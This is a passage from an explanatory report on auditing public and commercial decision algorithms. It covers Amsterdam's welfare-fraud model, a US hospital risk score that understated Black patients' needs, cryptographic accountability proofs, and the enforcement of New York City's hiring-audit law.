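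To get round this, the two sides agreed that the reporters would write tests and city staff would run them on the real records, sending back only totals. For each group, the totals showed how many people the model had flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, passed correctly and missed. The reporters received totals by sex, age, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship and parenthood, for the training data, the first test and the live pilot, and for the model before and after reweighting. They used these to confirm the city's findings and discovered the effect on parents.

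This gave the journalists much of what they had lacked in Rotterdam, where they had the model and the training data but no error rates for each group. It also kept applicants' bank balances and addresses off the journalists' computers. But the work took eight months and depended on the city's willingness to cooperate. A deployer with something to hide could refuse or send false totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that Amsterdam's totals were false, and the results broadly matched the city's unpublished internal reports.

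Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but outsiders who can't see the records cannot tell which figures are right.

Totals also limit what an auditor can check. Separate figures for women and for non-Dutch people cannot show how the model treated non-Dutch women, so the city would have had to run another analysis to test de Zwart's objection. Such tests also cannot correct the labels. If an investigator wrongly judged an application suspicious and the model flagged it, the flag counts as correct in the totals.

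### What the register still claims

In spring 2023, Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public website where government bodies describe their software. In the entry, *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), the city explains what Smart Check was for, what kinds of data it used and what staff did after it flagged an application. The city also emphasises that several employees handled each flagged application before anyone decided on it. Bagchi doubts that such checks are always meaningful, because people tend to accept what software suggests.

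The city last edited the entry on 10 September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink stopped the project. The entry now lists the status as "out of use" and the end date as September 2023, but its text still describes the pilot as under way. It states that the model can assess better than a staff member which applications need investigating, that it leads to fewer unnecessary investigations, and that it treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

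Those claims were reasonable after the early tests but are misleading now, because the entry omits the pilot's results and the reason for ending it. A resident who relied on the register would think that Amsterdam had given up a fairer and more accurate system. The city had the correct information and had published some of it on another website.

Other entries in the Algorithm Register have different gaps. In the entry for a face-scanning tool used to register people, Amsterdam lists the tool as "impactful" and in use but has left the field for impact assessments empty.

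### How much the registers leave out

The Dutch government opened the national register in December 2022. By 4 September 2025 it contained 1,074 algorithms, 662 of them from municipalities. Bagchi compared the entries of the ten largest cities. Amsterdam had 66, Utrecht 41, The Hague 37 and Rotterdam 18, while Almere had one and Breda and Nijmegen had none.

These numbers mostly measure willingness to register, which is voluntary. Breda had combined data to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods, knowing it had no legal basis to do so. Rotterdam's audit office had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms, more than three times as many as the city had registered. Nearly all the cities use software to check parking or to compare faces with passport photos, but only some register it. A city with no entries may therefore use more risky software than a city with dozens.

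Bagchi also asked the ten cities for their impact assessments of software that looks for fraud or scores people's risk. Only two met the legal deadline, and only four provided documents the study could use, covering 11 algorithms. Several cities struggled even to work out which systems they had, so making the register compulsory, as Bagchi recommends, would not be enough to make it complete. Even in Utrecht, one of the more open cities, the local audit office told officials to improve the public list and give the city council better information (Rekenkamer Utrecht, *Publiekssamenvatting Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes*, 2025).

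Britain has a similar national collection of records covering each tool's purpose, owner, data, role in decisions and risks. Since 2024 the government has required central departments to publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. The requirement did not cover local councils, so Ruth's council could have scored her housing benefit claim without publishing anything. Departments were slow to comply, and the collection held only a few dozen records in early 2025.

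### Do affected people use them?

Few Amsterdam residents seem to know about the city's algorithm register. In May 2023, during Smart Check's pilot year, the city invited 200 residents from an existing panel to take a survey, and 99 completed it. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*, 94 percent of respondents had never heard of the register, and only 52 percent had known that the city used algorithms. After the survey explained the register, 39 percent said they would use it and 45 percent weren't sure.

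The survey covered a small group of people willing to answer questions about algorithms, so awareness among all residents may have been even lower. It also didn't focus on welfare applicants. Still, 90 percent of respondents wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm. Some pointed out that the register would help them only if they already knew that the city had used an algorithm in their case.

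Journalists and campaigners can use a list of systems to request the documents behind it, as Bagchi did. Someone like Noor starts from a letter about her own application, so the letter needs to mention the software. In October 2023, Amsterdam accepted its audit office's advice to inform people personally about the use of their data. For systems already in use, it promised only to work out by the end of 2024 what was possible, given the labour, money and technical changes required.

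## A hospital risk score, and what an auditor has to see

Noor applied for welfare, so she at least knows to expect a decision. In many American hospitals, software selects patients for extra care they never asked for, and the patients it leaves out get no notice. In 2019 four researchers reported that one widely used product was leaving out Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. They found this by comparing patients' scores with their medical records, which outsiders can rarely do.

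### Predicting cost instead of illness

Hospitals run programmes that can give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients with the greatest needs. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the best-selling products. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

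At the large teaching hospital the researchers studied, the software automatically put forward for the programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help. The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They could see each patient's score, the insurance claims behind it, later medical costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew what the manufacturer had trained the software to predict.

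At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the highest-scoring 5 percent, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A smaller share of this spending went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share to emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the difference probably came from obstacles other than lack of coverage, such as transport,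 childcare, distrust of doctors or the way doctors treated them.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many Black patients the score had displaced. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups near that cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

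That widely quoted figure probably overstates what better software could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no one can know in advance. The researchers also trained three new scores on part of the data and tested them on the rest, which gives a more realistic estimate.

| What the score predicts | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
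|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the score somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that hopes to save money.

The choice of inputs can matter as well as the choice of target, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) studies the effect of inputs using the same hospital data. If people who live far from a clinic go less often, adding distance to a score will improve its predictions of cost but may make it worse at finding illness.

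Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent who would have been if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. The doctors could see details from each patient's records, so they had more information than Uber's reviewers apparently did, but they saw only one patient at a time.

### Why a patient could not have noticed

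Gloria, an invented patient, is Black and has diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease, anaemia and depression. Her risk score is at the 90th percentile, and her doctor doesn't enrol her in the programme. She has never heard of the programme or the score.

Suppose the hospital told Gloria, truthfully, that she had missed the cut-off because she had no operations last year and saw few specialists. She could check both facts, and she might take them as good news about her health. The hospital could also give her a counterfactual explanation, that she would have qualified if her care had cost more, which would be just as true and no more helpful. Neither explanation would mention race, because the software didn't use it. Gloria would see the problem only if she knew that white patients with her score tended to be healthier than she was.

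She might have learned more from one sentence of documentation stating that the score predicted cost. A doctor or patient group could then have asked whether people who struggle to get care would look healthier than they were. But predicting cost was normal in the industry, and cost usually rises with illness, so the sentence might not have worried anyone without accompanying figures.

### What the manufacturer and regulators did

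The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated their test on nearly 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, with everything else unchanged, and this reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers continued to work with the company without pay, hoping to put an improved score on the market.

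The article appeared in October 2019, up to six years after the hospital calculated the scores. That month, New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum makes the software, and asked it either to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

Federal rules took longer. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers that receive federal money have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use facts such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that they discriminate. This may cover many tools, since *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) quotes one insurer as saying it uses algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business".

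The duty to look for tools also fits this case poorly. It would cover the hospital score because the software used age and sex, but the racial bias came from what the software predicted. A similar product that used no such traits could have the same bias and fall outside this duty, although the general ban would still apply.

Another federal rule addressed the problem more directly. From January 2025, it required makers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, including what the tools predicted and how developers had tested them for fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement.

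### Four levels of access

Gloria's case is useful for comparing what auditors can learn from different kinds of access.

| What the auditor can use | What it can establish | What it would have shown about the hospital score |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: the auditor submits cases and reads the scores | Whether changing a fact changes the score | Race had no direct effect |
| Outcome data: real people's scores and what happened to them | Error rates, and whether a score means the same thing for each group | Black patients were sicker at the same score |
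| The model itself | How it combines facts, and where it might fail | A reasonable method of predicting cost |
| Documents and staff | What the developers wanted, and how people use the scores | The target was cost, and doctors changed little |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should always be able to submit their own cases and see the outputs. Training data and design documents are less conclusive evidence, because developers can build very different models from the same data and plans. Testing outputs also reveals little about trade secrets, works the same way for many products, and can be done before anyone uses the system. People are harder to test this way, because a hiring manager who knows that an auditor is watching may judge the test applications more carefully than real ones.

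*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a system's outputs. A system can accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. It can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Auditors with access to the model itself can search for failures more systematically and study its parts separately. Companies have resisted giving this access. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated.

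The two articles are compatible, since one argues for a minimum and the other warns against stopping there. But both focus on access to the system, and the hospital case depended more on access to information about patients. Patients' laboratory results revealed the harm, and knowing what the software was built to predict explained it. An auditor with unlimited use of the software could have submitted thousands of invented patients and read every number inside the model without discovering that the scores understated how sick real Black patients were.

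Documents can also help auditors spot a problem before a system does much damage. In about 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* suggests that an early audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting or abandon it. Such an audit could have identified the weighting as something to test, though it could not have measured the effect.

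Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, including protecting patients' privacy and preventing others from copying the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests through a controlled connection that doesn't let them copy the model, or work in a secure room under a duty of confidentiality. Amsterdam's staff did something similar when they ran journalists' tests on welfare records.

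How much information a company volunteers may also depend on who has the burden of proof. The company benefits from handing over as little as possible if the law presumes that its system is fair until an auditor proves otherwise, but it has a reason to open its records if it has to prove that the system is fair.

### Whether an explanation is true

Gloria's explanation would have been true, but people like Owen and CK can't easily tell whether theirs are true. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that nobody can establish from one decision and its explanation whether the explanation gives the real reason.

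They compare the problem to being turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer tells a man that he can't come in because he is wearing white shoes. The man can check that his shoes are white and that the bouncer has refused him. But the explanation also implies that the bouncer would refuse anyone in white shoes, which the man can't check from his own case. If he sees someone else in white shoes walk in, he knows that the shoes were not the reason, or at least not all of it.

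The same is true of a letter from a bank. Owen can confirm that he made four credit applications, but not that the bank refuses everyone else with a record like his. If applicants compared their letters, they might find two people with the same relevant facts but different results, which would show that something else had affected the decision.

It can take many comparisons to find such a pair. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small models on German credit records and swapped applicants' employment, age, sex and marital status, and status as foreigners with those of other applicants. The models' answers changed in 4.25 percent of the comparisons. At that rate, someone would need more than 100 comparisons to be 99 percent sure of finding a change. When they swapped only sex and marital status, the answers changed in 0.27 percent of comparisons, which would require well over 1,000. Few individuals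 could make that many comparisons, and a company can limit how many queries it accepts. A regulator or an organisation like Worker Info Exchange has a better chance.

Even many consistent explanations prove little. If the hospital had explained every patient's score truthfully, the explanations would all have agreed, and the software would still have underestimated Black patients' needs.

### Committing to a rule in advance

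A deployer could make its explanations easier to trust by proving that it had followed a fixed rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposes using cryptography to prove this without making the rule public.

The deployer first commits to its scoring rule. Before Ruth's council scores any claims, it runs the rule and a long random number through a standard mathematical function, which produces a short string of characters. The council publishes the string and keeps the rule and the number secret. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the council can't feasibly find a different rule that produces the same string. If a court later demands the rule, the council hands over the rule and the number, and the court repeats the calculation. If the council changed the rule after Ruth complained, the result won't match the published string.

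The random number prevents people from guessing the threshold. The threshold is a whole number from 0 to 100, so if the council committed to it alone, anyone could try the 101 possibilities until one produced the published string.

Ruth would still need to know that the council had applied this rule to her. The council could prove this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend shows her the balls, hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 right answers, he is convinced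 that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

The council could use a more elaborate proof of this kind to show that the rule it committed to gives 83 for the data in Ruth's file. Her adviser's software could check the proof without seeing the rule. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes combining such proofs with commitments in an audit log whose integrity anyone could verify. These proofs might also save people money. Wexler and colleagues (2023), who recommend zero-knowledge proofs for legal disputes, note that litigation after the event can be too expensive for those who need it most.

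A commitment made in advance can sometimes prove more than publishing the code would. An article on LSE's blog gives the example of a computerised lottery, where a reviewer who has all the code still can't confirm that the right person won, because the computer's random state during the draw is gone. If the organisers had committed to their source of random numbers beforehand, the reviewer could repeat the draw.

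In 2017, such proofs required far too much computation for large models. By 2024, researchers could prove in less than 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a particular output. Other researchers had built proofs that a hidden model met a chosen standard of fairness. The models that score loans and welfare claims are usually thousands of times smaller, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle to proving a single score. But neither the GDPR nor American credit law requires deployers to provide such proofs, and a company that benefits from secrecy has little reason to provide them voluntarily.

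The proofs also have a more basic limit. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. The manufacturer of the hospital score, for example, could have committed to the formula in 2013 and proved that every score followed from it, and Gloria would still have missed out. Proofs cannot correct bad data either. If Ruth's file wrongly records that she moved house, the council can still prove that it calculated her score correctly from that record.

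### Simple models compared with audited complex ones

Rudin would address many of these problems by requiring models that people can read. Blattner and Spiess, who worked on FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools, studied the drawbacks of such a requirement with Scott Nelson. Their 2021 paper, *Unpacking the Black Box*, compares it with letting lenders use complex models and auditing them before use.

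In their theory, a lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. A regulator also cares about other things, such as the gap between the scores of white and minority applicants. The regulator can't absorb a complex model, so it relies on a short description of how the predictions rise or fall with a few facts. It can ban all models that such a description doesn't fully capture, or it can allow complex models whose descriptions match values it has set.

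Suppose a lender has four equal-sized groups of applicants and uses two facts about them. The regulator thinks the lender's model is too hard on people with short credit histories, many of whom are recent immigrants, and wants their predicted chances of repayment raised by 5 percentage points. The regulator can describe or permit only one fact at a time. The table gives the model's predictions in percent.

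| Applicant | Lender's choice | Regulator's ideal | Audit of history length | Audit of missed payments | Simple model using missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None missed, long history | 95 | 95 | 95 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| None missed, short history | 85 | 90 | 90 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Some missed, long history | 75 | 75 | 75 | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| Some missed, short history | 55 | 60 | 60 | 57.5 | 67.5 |

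In the lender's model, people with short histories average 15 points less than people with long ones. If the regulator audits this gap and requires it to be 10 points, the lender raises predictions for everyone with a short history by 5 points and reaches the regulator's ideal. If the regulator audits missed payments instead, the lender raises everyone's prediction by 2.5 points and the 15-point gap remains. Yet a general-purpose explanation tool would describe missed payments, because they explain more of the lender's predictions. The simple model treats short and long histories alike, but it discards so much information that its predictions are furthest from the regulator's ideal.

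The general result follows the same logic. Call the lender's preferred predictions L and the regulator's R. An audit lets the regulator correct whatever part of their disagreement, L − R, the description captures. A simple model gives the regulator full control but loses whatever part of R the description can't capture. Auditing is therefore better for the regulator when

average of (L − R − best description of L − R)² < average of (R − best description of R)²

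Auditing works better than simple models if the two sides' disagreement is easier to describe than the regulator's ideal model. It works less well if the two sides disagree strongly in ways that a short description would leave out.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on the files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 facts to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years, while the simple model was a weighted sum of five. Each audit also described five facts. The general audit covered those that best predicted repayment, mostly signs of past trouble with debt, and the targeted audit covered those most closely related to minority status, such as a person's average card limit. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, and assumed that the lender approved anyone with at least an 85 percent predicted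 chance of repaying.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.6 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened. Giving everyone the same prediction would produce an error of about 0.13. The simple model achieved just over half of the unaudited model's reduction in error from that baseline, while the model with the targeted audit achieved nearly three-quarters and closed the approval gap. Even a simple model designed by the regulator left a gap of 1 point and had an error of 0.1142.

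In a second test, the regulator worried about losses in a recession. Both sides again did better with an audited complex model than with a simple one chosen by the regulator. But a lender allowed to choose its own simple model would have preferred that to either audit. Under the study's weighting of good and bad times, the lender's error would have been about 0.123 with that model and 0.130 or more with an audited one. The claim that both sides gain therefore depends on which simple model the law would allow.

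The study assumes a regulator who knows the data as well as the lender does, can work out an ideal model from it, and can make the lender match exact values. Such a regulator would hardly need the lender's cooperation. Real regulators usually have less data and fewer specialists, so auditing would probably work less well for them.

The study's simple model was also limited to five facts. A plain weighted sum of all 518 facts had an error of 0.0959, almost as low as the complex model's, so most of the simple model's disadvantage came from using so few. The study reports similar conclusions with ten and twenty facts. But Rudin's readable models can use more than that and can include curves, so the study is weaker evidence against her position than it first appears. Nobody could check a sum of 518 facts by hand, though.

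The theory also leaves out Owen. Its regulator doesn't publish the audit, and the comparison doesn't include the value of being able to understand or contest a refusal. He might accept a slightly less accurate model if he could check it.

The targeted audit did best because the regulator already knew where it disagreed with the lender. A similar audit at the hospital would have examined facts that separate illness from spending, such as frequent emergency visits by people who rarely see a specialist. To choose those facts, someone first had to suspect that cost was the wrong target. A law that requires audits has to specify what auditors should look for, as New York City's did when it made employers test their hiring software for bias.

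## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of how often hiring software selects people of each sex and race. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 after two delays. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software, so the law combines auditing with transparency by design. Two groups of researchers and the state's auditors have since checked how well the law works, and they found few published audits and many problems in those.

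### What employers must do

Imani, a hypothetical applicant who lives in Queens, applies for a job at a Manhattan insurance company that uses software to score each application. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, the company has duties towards her only if the score substantially assists or replaces human judgement.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. It would apply if the insurer gave Imani's score 51 percent of the weight, but not if it weighted the score and a manager's opinion of her CV equally. A computer must also have helped choose the factors or their weights, so a formula that people wrote by hand, like the one for English exam grades, would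 not count. The law also doesn't cover software that looks for people to invite to apply, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions.

Before using a tool the law covers, an employer needs an independent audit less than a year old. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

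The insurer must tell Imani at least ten business days beforehand that it will use the software and what qualifications and characteristics the software assesses. A general statement on its careers page is enough, even if it doesn't mention her job. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the insurer doesn't have to offer one. If it rejects her, this law doesn't require it to tell her the score or its reasons.

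The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. They add that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job posting, which leaves the cost unclear.

### Working out an impact ratio

The main result of each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The city's rule gives the example of a tool that screens CVs. These are four of the seven racial and ethnic groups in that example.

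| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

For Black applicants, 43.6 percent divided by 51.7 percent gives 0.84. The auditor also compares men with women and each combination of sex and race with every other, which makes 23 ratios in this example.

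Employers usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that a hiring method harms the group. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and it can flag gaps that may be due to chance and miss gaps that are unlikely to be. In the city's example, Native American women fall below the threshold with a ratio of 0.79, but the tool selected seven of only 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Black applicants pass with a ratio of 0.84, but the groups are large enough that a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if the tool treated Black and white applicants alike.

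Local Law 144 doesn't set 0.8 or any other figure as a pass mark. In the city's second example, which involves a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer would have to publish that figure but could keep using the tool under this law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The impact ratio also doesn't measure how well the tool chose, because it takes no account of which applicants could do the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually score close to 1. The error rates in the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, depended on who went on to reoffend.

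### Applicants of unrecorded race

According to a note under the city's first example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and only has to report their number.

If 22 of the 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 170 of 412 Black applicants, or 41.3 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.798, just under four-fifths. If the 250 had the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio would drop below 0.8 if the tool had selected six or fewer of them. At its usual rate, it would have selected about 17. If all 250 were Black and rejected, the ratio would be 0.51. All three results hold only if the white selection rate stays the same.

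Auditors can't fill this gap with estimates, because the city forbids them to infer anyone's race or sex from other data. Blattner and her colleagues made such inferences from names and addresses when they studied credit cards.

### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample of 391 employers came mostly from those that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email.

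The researchers don't conclude from these numbers that lawbreaking is widespread. An employer with no audit online may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to its use, or may never have heard of the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is true, and only some of them involve breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They can count the employers that visibly complied but not how many of the others were required to.

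The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs based in New York. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its software was not the kind the law covers.

Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of a company's website. Even finding a report wouldn't have helped Imani much, because none explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Amsterdam had tested its caseworkers, but New York employers don't have to publish selection rates for human recruiters, so she also couldn't tell whether a person would treat her more fairly.

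Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be rational, since a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's penalties. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give less priority to cases based on unequal results, but rejected applicants can still sue.

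### What 116 audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

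Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This weakens the suspicion that employers publish only flattering results, though an audit with 23 ratios has many chances to produce a low one.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be, much as in the example of the 250 applicants. They found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28 percent could be if the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones. Both figures describe the worst case, so they show how uncertain the audit results are and are not estimates of bias.

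The law also lets employers pool their data with other users of the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. Suppose a large employer screens 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants and selects 500 and 480 of them, respectively. A small employer screens 100 of each and selects 50 and 25. The small employer selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, a ratio of 0.50, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.92. Readers of actual audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from HireVue, a maker of interview software, that seemed to include results from the same analysis, which the pooling rule might allow.

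An employer with too little data of its own can use test data instead, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. The city set no standards for test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data that produced the same selection rate for every group, so neither could show how the tool treats real applicants.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

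Comparing audits from different years was also difficult. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use in 86 percent of audits, although the law requires it, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most of the people assessed, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

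### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors tested the city's 311 helpline by calling with complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits the law requires and conducted the overlapping HireVue audits.

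The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. The department had taken the companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. Both reviews therefore covered only employers that had made a visible effort to comply, and nobody had checked the much larger number that had published nothing.

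The city defended itself by saying it lacked the means. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the City Council that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for this law, and had received few complaints. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because the department relied on complaints and its helpline had lost most of the test calls.

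The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up ways to look for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

### Why the law reveals so little

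The employer decides whether the law applies. Imani's protection depends on how much weight the insurer gives her score, which only the insurer knows. Two companies could use the same product to fill the same kind of job, and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. That would remove the easiest way to avoid an audit, though employers could still fail to disclose that they have the software.

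Imani can't sue an employer under this law for failing to publish an audit. She can complain to the department, which asks for the name and type of the tool. If the insurer sent her no notice, she won't know the tool's name, or even that the insurer used one. Relying on complaints therefore works worst against the employers that disclose least. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations and rarely did.

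The data is mostly out of reach too. The law requires the employer to make sure an audit exists but places no duty on the vendor, which usually runs the model and may hold the records of many employers. The auditor needs only counts of who applied and who advanced, far less than the researchers could access in the hospital case. The city doesn't collect the finished audits. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit them to the enforcing agency in a standard format, and the agency to keep every year's version in one public place. Such an archive would have saved them most of their search and made it harder to replace an embarrassing audit unnoticed.

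Wright and colleagues still see some value in the law, because it can make employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. The employer that avoided such tools in New York may be an example. It is unknown whether its human recruiters discriminate less than the software would have, since the law doesn't require audits of their decisions.

### More enforcement, the same rules

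Enforcement may have become more likely in 2026. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department early in the year, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department also has a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* said Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

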